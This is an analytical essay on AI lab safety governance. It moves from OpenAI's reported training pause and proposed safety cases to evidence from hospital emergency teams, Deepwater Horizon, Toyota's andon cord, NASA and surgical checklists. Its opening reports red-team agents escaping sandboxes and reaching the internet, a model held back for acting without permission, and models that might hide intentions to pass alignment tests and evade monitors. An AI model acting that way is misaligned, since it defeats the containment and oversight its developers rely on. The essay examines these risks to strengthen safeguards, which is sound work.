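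OpenAI ended its September pause on October 1, after 11 days, and resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, using previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring and its means of shutting runs down.

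The Tribune quotes a statement in which OpenAI concluded that its testing had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. Routes that are difficult to exploit, or that the monitors would notice, could still exist. That may be reasonable if the lab can stop a run within seconds, but it is a lower standard than containment. In November, OpenAI wrote that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and continuously tests whether they can get out.

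A lab that has fixed every flaw its testers found may still have flaws they missed. It could estimate how many by having two teams search separately. If one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all flaws, there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain unfound. Two teams that use the same model will tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. Even a rough estimate would give the lab a figure to agree on before anyone asks to restart.

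### Safety cases for training

On September 28, during its pause, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of argument that Google DeepMind requires before general release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deployment, but OpenAI would apply the idea much earlier, during training.

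The main claim in such a case might be that a training run won't harm anyone outside the lab. Three further claims, each needing its own evidence, could support it: the model is unlikely to try to escape, the sandbox will hold if it does try, and monitoring will stop it in time if the sandbox fails. These match the three parts of OpenAI's guidelines, which are alignment training, containment and monitoring.

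The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the planned measures. Developers would clean up their training tasks and penalise models that exploit flaws in them. They would track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. They would use saved versions of the model to attack the sandbox and every service it could reach. An urgent alert would page someone and pause the run automatically. Developers would keep transcripts in storage that nobody can alter, which would help the next post-incident review. The guidelines cover only RL training, so internal and public use would need separate arguments.

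Suppose each of the three defences fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But a model that has learned to hide its intentions might both pass the alignment tests and evade the monitor, which would make the risk far higher. A good safety case needs an argument that the defences don't share a weakness like this, which is probably harder to establish than each defence's failure rate.

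Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was already safe. An AI lab that has promised a launch date could easily make the same assumption about its system.

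Someone therefore has to be able to reject the argument. In the nuclear industry, that is usually a regulator. OpenAI said on November 18 that it had introduced safety cases. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's separate proposal for international standards would not create a system for licensing or approving models. Without one, a developer could end up accepting its own case. Amodei's proposal of November 30 would go further by letting regulators block training as well as releases when they find the risk unacceptable.

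### GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's November delay

At the start of September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. By the end of the month, before any public incident, it had decided not to release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model sometimes acted without permission in tests. Safety evidence about one version doesn't automatically apply to the next, so the safety case has to be renewed for each new version.

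It is less clear whether the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is final. OpenAI describes the model as an example of holding models back when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards", so a later release is possible. Releasing it later would be another restart decision, and it would help outsiders to know what the model has to do differently.

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it was moving pre-training of its next model, which hadn't started, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects are continuing. The company also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of one while testing it further.

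Anthropic is using the time to make its model weights harder to steal and its models more reliable. It is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. That number shows a lot of effort, but not whether Anthropic will be ready in January, because we don't know how serious the issues were or how many remain. The company will judge its own readiness.

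Mathur reports that Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay therefore sets Anthropic back against its competitors, which gives it a reason to decide on schedule that it is satisfied. According to Fortune, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued in August for tools to coordinate such pauses across labs and countries.

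Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait is narrower, and gives researchers time to examine a new model before it influences its successor. A delay makes sense there because a model that hides flaws in its research could pass them on.

Two weeks is short, though. METR and Redwood visited OpenAI three times over 18 days to examine a single known incident. Amodei himself proposes that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as Anthropic's. A fixed wait also ends whether or not anyone has finished checking. Anthropic could make 14 days the minimum and keep the model out of this research until a named reviewer, from outside the team that wants to use it, has signed a written assessment.

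## Whether workers use the right to stop or call for help

A reviewer who can hold back a model may still approve it, and an engineer who can stop a test may still let it run. Hospitals, gas companies, car factories and NASA gave people similar rights long before AI labs did. The strongest evidence on whether people use these rights comes from hospitals, because researchers there could assign the right at random.

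### Hospital teams that ward staff could call

Patients on ordinary wards often show signs of trouble, such as a very fast pulse, for hours before their hearts stop. Hospitals have long had teams that respond to cardiac arrests, but a medical emergency team comes earlier, while the patient is getting worse.

*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) tested medical emergency teams in 23 Australian hospitals, 12 randomly chosen to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as usual. *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams* (Chrysochoou and Gunn, 2006) describes how staff in the 12 hospitals prepared for four months. They attended lectures, watched videos and learned when to call, with the criteria attached to their ID badges. They could call if a patient's pulse was below 40 or above 140, for example, or simply because they were seriously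 worried about the patient. The investigators then compared the two groups of hospitals for six months.

| Per 1,000 admissions | With a team | Without | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | 8.7 | 3.1 | 0.01% |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.31 | 1.64 | 74% |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.06 | 1.18 | 75% |
| Unplanned admissions to intensive care | 4.19 | 4.68 | 60% |
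| Any of these three emergencies | 5.31 | 5.86 | 64% |

Calls nearly tripled, so staff clearly used the new right, but they often didn't call for patients who met the criteria. Among qualifying patients who later went into intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%. That figure excludes qualifying patients who recovered on the ward, so the share for all qualifying patients could be different. Staff called much more reliably once the emergency was obvious. They called for 95% of qualifying patients whose hearts stopped, but for only 8% of other qualifying patients who died unexpectedly.

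The extra calls made no clear difference to patients, although the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The investigators had planned to detect a 30% fall in emergencies, but emergencies were rarer and hospitals varied more than they expected. Chrysochoou and Gunn report that the trial would have needed more than 100 hospitals. They still think it self-evident that treating patients early is better, but their own medical centre had run such a team for over five years and its staff believed in it.

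After the four months of training, each hospital had to keep up staff awareness on its own, and some seem to have done this better than others. Cretikos, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *The effectiveness of implementation of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, surveyed nurses in the 12 hospitals. In hospitals where nurses knew the criteria, understood what the team was for and thought well of it, early calls made up a larger share of all calls. Those attitudes may have encouraged early calls, or good experiences with the team may have improved the attitudes.

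Two years later, *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events* (Chen, Bellomo and colleagues, 2009) reported that hospitals with a larger share of early calls had fewer cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths. For every 10% increase in that share, there were about two fewer unexpected arrests per 10,000 admissions. Part of this link is built into the definition of an "early" call, which weakens it as evidence that calling early works. A call counted as early only if it was not associated with an arrest or death, so a hospital that had fewer arrests for any reason would tend to have a larger share of early calls. The study also found no link with unplanned admissions to intensive care, or with the three kinds of emergency combined.

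### Why later reviews of these teams disagree

Most studies of medical emergency teams compare a hospital before and after it introduced one. *Effects of Rapid Response Systems on Clinical Outcomes* (Ranji, Auerbach and colleagues, 2007) found that in such studies deaths were 18% lower afterwards and cardiac arrests 27% lower. But hospitals without a team in the MERIT trial improved by similar amounts during the trial. Hospital care was probably getting better anyway, and a before-and-after study would have attributed that improvement to the team.

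Later reviews differ mainly in how much weight they give to studies of this kind. Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon's *Rapid response systems* (2015) pooled 29 studies, 24 of which had no comparison group from the same period. In adults, deaths were 13% lower and cardiac arrests 35% lower. In the few studies with stronger designs, the reductions were 9% and 26%. Cochrane's *Checklists and specialist teams to recognise and manage sick people in hospital* (2021) drew on four randomised trials with about 455,000 patients and found that the teams may make little or no difference to deaths or arrests. By contrast, AHRQ's *Failure To Rescue*, a review for the US government's healthcare research agency, concluded that the teams may greatly reduce both, but rated the evidence as weak and found no randomised trials that fitted its criteria.

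The most recent of these reviews, *Medical Emergency Systems/ Rapid Response Teams for adult in-hospital patients* (Allan, Yeung and colleagues, 2024), reports that none of three randomised trials found a significant fall in cardiac arrests, while 39 of 56 other studies did. It still makes a weak recommendation that hospitals consider having a rapid response team.

The evidence is mixed on whether MERIT's staff called the teams too rarely for them to do much good. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* describes a single hospital that spent 12 months preparing its staff. Its team received 48.7 calls per 1,000 surgical patients, 5.6 times MERIT's rate, and fewer patients died in the long term. But across the studies that Maharaj and colleagues pooled, hospitals with more calls did not have significantly fewer deaths.

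The safest conclusion for an AI lab is that giving people the right to stop work or call for help, and training them to use it, can produce many more calls. A rise in calls doesn't prove that the lab is safe, so it also needs to know how many qualifying events nobody called about and whether responders could do anything useful. AHRQ notes that decades after hospitals began introducing rapid response teams, staff still often call them late or not at all.

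### How gas and water workers stop

A nurse who calls a medical emergency team brings in help without interrupting much. Stopping a job is harder, and there is less research on it. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry for *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*. They concluded that whether workers stop a job depends on the circumstances as well as on their willingness.

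Some of those circumstances would be familiar in an AI lab. Workers feared how others would react, disagreed about the risk, or doubted that anyone would find them credible. Experience and job security mattered too. Stopping was easier when workers could cite a written policy as the reason, and when managers and teammates supported them. But what people say in focus groups about stopping may differ from what they do.

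*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) is based on three months of observation at a water utility, where one of the researchers went out with six repair crews. The crews often stopped jobs, usually by handing them to another crew, and didn't regard this as a safety decision. They found it easy to stop when they could present stopping as the best way to get the job done.

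Procedures had less effect. A checklist might make a crew consider stopping, but it seldom led to a stop, because the next crew would face the same rule at the same site. Formal stop-work policies can also harm the workers they are meant to protect. Havinga and colleagues point out that many companies have workers sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, and managers can then hold them responsible if there is an accident.

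The study counted as stopping any job that a crew considered leaving unfinished at the planned time, so it doesn't show how often workers stop in the face of serious danger. Six crews over three months are also far too few to show whether stopping prevents accidents. Still, the study suggests a useful change for AI labs, which is to offer an alternative to ending a test. The engineer at 2.10 may find it easier to move a suspicious test to a computer with no network connection and finish it there than to end it. She has to be able to arrange the alternative herself at night, and it has to be safer than the original. Handing the same test to another team would leave the danger unchanged.

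### The right to stop on the Deepwater Horizon

When the Deepwater Horizon's well blew out in April 2010, the rig's crew already had the right to stop work under the policies of both BP, which was drilling the well, and Transocean, which owned the rig.

That evening, the crew tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was keeping oil and gas out. They lowered the pressure inside the well and watched for it to rise again. It did, and at one point the gauge on the drill pipe read 1,400 pounds per square inch when it should have stayed at zero. According to the presidential commission that reported in January 2011, some of the men discussed the reading and put it down to a "bladder effect", an explanation that experts later rejected. They repeated the test on a different pipe, saw no flow for 30 minutes and accepted that result, even though the pressure in the drill pipe remained high.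 Less than two hours later, gas reached the rig and exploded.

Several people had seen the strange reading, and any of them could have stopped the job. But they had convinced themselves that the well was safe, so the right to stop an unsafe job didn't seem to apply. The commission noted that neither the regulator nor the industry had a standard procedure for running or interpreting the test. A rule that any unexplained pressure counts as a failed test might have helped more than a general right to stop.

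Fear may also have played a part, though the evidence is mixed. In a safety survey Transocean had commissioned on the rig about a month earlier, about 46% of the crew members surveyed felt that some workers feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The survey also rated the rig as relatively strong in many aspects of safety management. Nobody has shown that fear kept a particular person quiet that night.

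Authority did become a problem after the explosions. The rig had an emergency system for disconnecting from the well. The chief engineer testified that the man at the controls said he needed permission to use it, and that someone on the bridge called out that he couldn't without the installation manager's approval. The man at the controls did press the button, but the rig failed to disconnect, so the delay may have changed nothing. Still, it shows that a crew with a general right to stop work can be unsure who may take the most drastic step.

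A separate federal investigation listed the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings as a contributing cause. The 2013 offshore rule then required companies to give workers the right to stop work, which this crew already had. The rule also required companies to name one person with ultimate authority. This was more clearly an improvement, because it addressed the kind of confusion that arose on the bridge.

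### What came with the cord at Toyota and NUMMI

Toyota workers routinely signal for help. In a 1992 case study for Harvard Business School, Kazuhiro Mishina reported that workers at Toyota's Kentucky plant each pulled the andon cord nearly a dozen times per shift on average. Typically, only one of those pulls stopped the line, because the team leader dealt with the other problems in time.

The best-known attempt to move this system to a different workforce was in Fremont, California. General Motors closed its factory there in 1982 after years of poor quality, strikes and high absenteeism. Two years later it reopened the factory as NUMMI, a joint venture with Toyota, which ran production. Paul Adler, who studied the plant, reported in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1993 that about 85% of its first workers came from the old factory. Absenteeism fell from above 20% to about 3 or 4%. By the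 end of 1986, productivity was roughly double that of the old factory.

The cord came with several other changes. John Shook, who worked for Toyota on the venture, wrote in 2010 that workers could count on a team leader to come and help within the time they had for each car. Managers were supposed to thank workers for exposing a problem and look for its cause rather than someone to blame. NUMMI also promised not to lay off workers unless the company's survival was at risk. When sales slumped in the late 1980s, it kept them on and gave them training and improvement projects. Workers therefore had less reason to fear losing their jobs for stopping the line.

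GM later installed similar andon cords in some of its other factories, but the radio programme *This American Life* reported in 2010 that workers in some of those factories got yelled at when they pulled the cord.

All of this evidence is observational, so we can't tell how much the cord, job security or other changes mattered. NUMMI also had new managers, a new production system and extensive training, and many of its workers had been unemployed for a long time. Some might have accepted almost any system that gave them their jobs back.

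Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter, writing for union activists in *Choosing Sides* (1988), interpreted the system more harshly, calling it "management by stress". If nobody pulled the cord, managers could conclude that the line had slack, then speed it up or remove workers until the lights came on again. On this view, frequent pulls show that people are working at their limit rather than that they feel safe.

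The cord also didn't protect workers from every kind of harm. In 1993, California's safety regulator cited NUMMI for giving too little attention to repetitive strain when introducing a new model. A worker can pull the cord after seeing a problem on one car, such as a loose part, but repetitive strain injuries develop over thousands of cars.

An AI lab can copy some of these conditions more easily than others. It can send help within minutes and replace the computing time that teams lose. Lasting job security is harder to promise, and a researcher whose visa or unvested shares depend on her job may have more to lose than a car worker did. The lab would also benefit from counting calls for help separately from stops, because counting only stops at the Kentucky plant would have missed about nine-tenths of the problems that workers raised.

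### Challenger, Columbia and the reforms between them

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber rings sealing the joints in the boosters. NASA managers objected to the advice. Thiokol's managers conferred privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. A seal failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

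The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster found that the officials who made the final launch decision hadn't known about the engineers' objection. NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months and redesigned the joint that had failed. It also created a safety office that reported directly to the head of the agency, and a confidential system for reporting hazards. Both closely resemble what people now propose for AI labs.

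In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't pursue the requests. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but never sent it because he didn't want to jump the chain of command. Not jumping the chain of command is the kind of unspoken rule that Detert and Edmondson later described. The foam had made a hole in the wing, and Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth on February 1, killing all seven crew members.

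The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the organisational causes of the Challenger disaster had returned. Managers had grown used to foam strikes because earlier ones hadn't destroyed a shuttle. The schedule was tight, and the safety staff had little influence. NASA had a central safety office, but many of the shuttle's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding. Engineers had to prove that Columbia was in danger, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced much the same demand before the Challenger launch in 1986. OpenAI's default-to-pause rule reverses this burden of proof.

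The shuttle probably became safer after the reforms. It completed 87 missions between the two disasters. If the risk had still been one loss in 25 flights, as the record up to Challenger suggests, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row would have been only about 3%. If the risk had been one in 50 all along, the chance would have been about 17%. But the redesigned joint could account for the improvement without any change in how managers treated warnings.

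Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who had written a book about Challenger, worked with the Columbia board and helped write its chapter on the parallels between the two accidents. Her explanation may well be right, but the board didn't identify the same causes independently.

### The stops that nobody investigates

Inquiries begin with a disaster and work backwards, so they nearly always find a warning that someone ignored. They don't examine warnings that people ignored without harm, or stops that prevented an accident. Suppose workers on a group of oil rigs stop dangerous jobs 200 times in a year and fail to stop one. The public will read a long report about the one failure and probably never hear of the 200 stops.

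NASA failed to act on the foam that hit Columbia, but it had stopped work over other safety concerns. It called off Challenger's launch the day before the disaster because of a stuck bolt on the hatch and then high winds. In June 2002, an inspector noticed tiny, hard-to-see cracks in the metal liners of a shuttle's fuel lines, and NASA grounded the whole fleet until October. The grounding delayed Columbia's last mission, which took off seven months after the inspector found the cracks.

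Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Vaughan argued in her book that the managers who approved Challenger's launch had largely followed NASA's rules, and that the engineers' evidence looked weak at the time. Their charts showed that hot gas had leaked past a seal on a warm day as well as a cold one.

This defence has limits. In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley analysed the data available before the Challenger launch, including flights with no damage to the seals. They estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic failure at that morning's temperature. The engineers hadn't made this calculation, and they had only a few hours to prepare their case. But waiting for warmer weather would have done NASA little harm compared with a 13% chance of losing the crew.

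The successful stops at NASA were also backed by either a defect that inspectors could show people, such as a crack or a stuck bolt, or a written limit, as with wind. The failed warnings about cold seals and foam came from engineers who had to argue from incomplete data against managers who wanted to continue.

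## Whether checklists, training and inspections change behaviour

A right to stop work leaves a lot to the person who holds it. A procedure can leave less to them by specifying which steps to take and when, especially if the organisation trains people in it and checks that they follow it. In the 2000s, hospitals reported very large improvements from a few such procedures. Other hospitals then copied them on a much larger scale, which provides a good test of whether a procedure works by itself.

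### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm who the patient is and which operation they are doing, check that the patient has had antibiotics, introduce themselves by name, and count the sponges.

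In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, including Tanzania and the United States. They followed one group of patients before introducing the checklist and another group afterwards in the same operating rooms.

Ontario provided a much larger test. In 2010 the province began publishing how often each hospital used a surgical safety checklist, so nearly all its hospitals adopted one within about two years. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted its checklist with three months after.

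| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |
| Support | A local leader, a full-time data collector and visits from the researchers | Educational programmes at most hospitals, but no required team training |

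Deaths roughly halved in the eight hospitals. In Ontario both changes were small enough to be chance.

Perhaps Ontario's teams didn't really use the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations, but these figures were self-reported. In an editorial described in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted the figures and thought three months was too short for an effect to appear. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. Deaths there fell only among patients whose checklist was complete. But this doesn't prove that completing the checklist prevented deaths, because a team may skip items when a patient is already bleeding badly.

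In a commentary published by Longwoods, some of the checklist's Canadian promoters objected to the Ontario study's method and feared the study would harm patients. Two of them had helped run the Toronto part of the original checklist study, so they had a stake in its result.

The Ontario study covered more than 200,000 operations and could easily have detected a halving of deaths, so weak statistical power doesn't explain why it found no effect that large. It couldn't rule out a smaller benefit, because its results fit anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. It measured six fewer deaths per 10,000 patients. If that effect was real, it would save roughly 250 lives a year in Ontario, so "no significant reduction" shouldn't be read as "useless".

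A general improvement in surgery can't easily explain the Ontario result either, since it would have made the checklist look better. It could more easily explain the result at the eight hospitals, although their study lasted less than a year. People may also work more carefully when they know they are in a study, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Complications fell whether or not an observer was in the room, but the teams knew about the study either way.

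Data collectors at the eight hospitals tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. At one hospital, teams completed all six for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Those six steps can't account for the fall. The team introductions and briefings might, but nobody could measure how often they took place.

Later studies haven't settled the matter. A 2016 review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, found that the checklist did not reliably reduce complications. In Scotland, surgical deaths fell by 36.6% after hospitals adopted the checklist, with no such trend among non-surgical patients, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024). But the checklist was one part of a national safety programme. The best evidence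 in its favour is probably a trial that Arvid Haugen and colleagues published in 2015, in which surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals adopted the checklist in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but that could have been chance.

### Before-and-after bias

Suppose a group of hospitals introduces a checklist, and its infections fall from 100 in one year to 75 in the next. Over the same period, infections at similar hospitals without the checklist fall from 100 to 80, because both groups have started using a better disinfectant. The checklist hospitals would presumably have had about 80 infections anyway, so the checklist prevented 5, or about 6%. A before-and-after study of the checklist hospitals would report a 25% reduction, which includes the effect of the disinfectant.

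The bias gets worse if organisations act after an unusually bad year, as they often do, because the next year will probably be better whatever they change. Likewise, an AI lab that rewrites its rules after a disastrous month will very likely have a better one next.

### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

Patients in intensive care often have a catheter in a large vein near the heart, and bacteria that get in along it can kill them. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues reported on 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan, in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (2006). Staff used a checklist of five precautions, such as washing their hands and cleaning the patient's skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine. After 16 to 18 months, the average infection rate had fallen from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use, and the median rate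 had fallen from 2.7 to zero.

A median of zero is weak evidence that infections were eradicated, because a typical unit had only about 450 catheter-days in three months. At a rate of 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, it would average 0.6 infections per quarter and have none in about half of all quarters by luck. The fall in the average rate is more informative, but there was no comparison group, nearly half the units supplied no baseline figures, and nobody checked how often staff followed the precautions.

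The checklist was also a small part of what changed. Each unit appointed a doctor and a nurse to lead the work, and the researchers coached them and held conference calls every two weeks. Units put all the supplies on one cart. If a doctor skipped a precaution, staff could stop the procedure unless it was an emergency. Teams saw their own infection figures every month. The project also wrote to hospital chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine. Only 13 of the 67 hospitals included it in their catheter kits before the letter, but six weeks later 56 had it in stock.

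England tried to repeat this in a programme called Matching Michigan, which ran from 2009 to 2011 and covered nearly all the country's intensive care units. In adult units, infections fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days over 20 months. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* (2025) describes this as a 60% reduction but cautions that units varied a lot in how they detected and reported infections.

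Infections didn't fall any faster once a group of units had been through the training. Groups joined at different times, and each new group started at about the rate that the previous group had reached after training. A simple before-and-after study would have made the programme look very successful. Infections that patients had picked up before they reached intensive care, which the programme didn't target, fell in parallel with the rest. Units that sent people to both training days supplied better data, but their infection rates were no lower.

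Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, call this a failure to outperform the secular trend, meaning the improvement already under way. In 11 of the 17 participating units they visited, the main or only response to the programme was to set up a system to collect infection data. The recommended precautions were already common, including in two units that hadn't joined.

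The English programme promoted precautions that most staff already knew, and it added little to the existing trend. The precautions themselves may still work, because earlier national campaigns had promoted much the same ones and may have caused part of that trend.

Mary Dixon-Woods had also studied the original project, with a team that included two of its organisers. In *Explaining Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011) argue that crediting the checklist leaves out most of what made the project work. Units felt pressure to join because others had. Their staff then became part of a network of colleagues who expected them to improve, and they came to see infections as a problem they could solve. Many had previously accepted infections as a normal part of intensive care. Infection data acted as "a disciplinary force", and the organisers were willing to be tough with units that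 fell short. The account is plausible, but the researchers constructed it after the project had succeeded, and they had no failed version of the project for comparison.

### Team training

In December 1978 a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The flight engineer mentioned that fuel was running low, but nobody made the captain act on it. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Airlines responded to accidents like this with crew resource management, training in which crews practise sharing information, questioning the captain and dividing up tasks.

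Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of crew resource management training in 2001. Pilots generally liked the training, and it usually improved their attitudes to teamwork. In studies that observed crews, often in simulators, behaviour mostly improved too. Salas and colleagues could not establish whether the training made flying safer. In a 2008 meta-analysis of 16 studies, Paul O'Connor and colleagues found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge, but too little evidence about accidents to draw a conclusion.

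Robert Helmreich, a psychologist who helped develop the training, acknowledged that a small number of pilots came out of it more hostile to teamwork than before, and that attitudes tended to slip back over time, even with refresher courses. He also thought nobody would ever prove the training's effect on crashes, because airline crashes are too rare and the courses too varied.

Deaths after surgery are common enough for researchers to measure whether they fall after staff training. Julia Neily and colleagues reported in 2010 on 108 US veterans' hospitals, 74 of which had trained their operating-room staff in methods borrowed from aviation. Those 74 hospitals prepared for two months, closed their operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists could train together, and then had a year of coaching by phone. Deaths fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the 34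 still waiting for training.

This study had a comparison group, which makes it much better evidence than most of the checklist studies, but hospitals were not assigned to the training at random. The trained hospitals began with 17 deaths per 1,000 operations and the others with 15, and both groups ended at 14. The trained hospitals may have improved more simply because they started out worse. But deaths fell further the longer a hospital had been in the programme, as one would expect if the training worked.

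Some programmes try to change attitudes directly. Safety climate is workers' shared impression of how much their organisation really values safety, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. In a 2019 systematic review of attempts to improve safety climate, Jin Lee and colleagues found only 19 studies that met their criteria, 17 of which reported a significant improvement.

That success rate is less impressive than it looks because about half the studies only compared answers before and after the programme, and journals are more likely to publish successes. Workers who have just attended a safety course also know which answers their employer wants. The review is fair evidence that programmes can change questionnaire answers, but weak evidence that they prevent accidents.

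### Random inspections in California

It is hard to tell from ordinary records whether safety inspections work, because inspectors often visit a workplace after someone has been hurt. Injuries would usually fall afterwards even if the inspector did nothing. California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem in some of its inspections by choosing workplaces at random from a list of those in dangerous industries.

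David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson studied these inspections in a 2012 paper in *Science*. They matched 409 workplaces that the agency had inspected with 409 that it could have chosen but didn't. In the years after an inspection, the inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries than the others, and their injury costs were 26% lower. They found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

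This study is the strongest evidence here that an outside check can change an outcome. The effect is modest, as expected from a single visit. The study can't separate the effects of fines, useful advice and fear of another visit. The firms also mostly dealt with known hazards, such as unguarded machines, which an inspector can see by walking around.

### What the successes had in common

Leaders did something visible in several of these programmes. The letters in Michigan worked because a chief executive, unlike a ward nurse, can change what a hospital buys. Dov Zohar reported a more direct test in 2002 at a maintenance centre. Each week, researchers told supervisors how often workers said their supervisor had talked to them about safety. The supervisors talked about safety more, minor injuries fell, and workers wore earplugs more often. None of these changes happened in the comparison groups.

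Measurement comes up just as often, but it isn't enough on its own. Ontario measured checklist use and published the results. Most hospitals had nearly perfect scores, but patients' outcomes hardly changed. The English units that responded only by collecting data were similar. Michigan's teams counted infections, which is harder to fake than a tick on a form, and they had people whose job was to act on the count.

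The effect of local ownership is harder to judge. The eight surgical hospitals adapted the checklist to their own routines, and each had a local leader. South Carolina later offered its hospitals a voluntary twelve-part programme for teams of clinicians and executives, described in *Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists* (Berry and colleagues, 2017). In the 14 hospitals that finished it, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% over three years, while deaths in the other 44 didn't fall. But hospitals that volunteer for a long programme and finish it are probably better run anyway. Urbach and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Ontario, assuming that early adopters were keener, and found that early adopters did no better than the rest.

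Enforcement has the best evidence, because of the random inspections in California. In Michigan, nurses provided a form of enforcement at the bedside, where they could stop a doctor who skipped a step. They could do so because the rule was specific, and it is much easier to tell a senior colleague "You haven't washed your hands" than "I don't think this is safe".

No study has tested these conditions separately. Matching Michigan had most of them on paper, including a local team with a senior manager, training, and regular feedback on infections, but it did no better than the trend. *Does quality improvement improve quality* (Dixon-Woods and Martin, 2016) describes the evidence for healthcare improvement programmes in general as "very mixed" and lists applying the methods faithfully as one difficulty. A lab that adopted all of these conditions could therefore also see little benefit.

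### From common infections to rare AI incidents

Before the Michigan project, its units were reporting 695 catheter infections a year. An AI lab has too few serious incidents to judge a new procedure by counting them. Suppose a lab averages two a year. Even if a new procedure did nothing, the lab would have about a 40% chance of one or no incidents the following year, so its leaders could easily credit the procedure by mistake. Helmreich had the same problem with airline crashes, and it is harder for AI labs because they have a much shorter history and change their models every few months.

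Some of the work around an incident happens often enough to measure. A lab may have hundreds of alerts a year, and it can record how many of them responders resolved or paused within 30 minutes. A rise from 60 out of 100 alerts one year to 85 out of 100 the next would be very unlikely to happen by chance. Something other than a new procedure could still have caused the rise, so the lab could give the procedure to half its teams first, chosen by lottery, and compare them with the other half. Checking RL environments for faults is even better suited to this kind of comparison, because a lab has so many environments.

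Faster responses are a change in behaviour, and the hospital emergency teams in the previous section show that behaviour can change a lot without a clear benefit to patients. The link between behaviour and outcomes was stronger in Michigan because earlier research had connected the five precautions with fewer infections. Nobody has comparable evidence about which checks keep a capable model inside a sandbox.

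Checklists are likely to help an AI lab most with steps that everyone agrees on but people sometimes forget, such as testing the stop command before a run or confirming that the monitor is on. Inspectors could also check these steps, and could run an unannounced live drill as well as read the policy.

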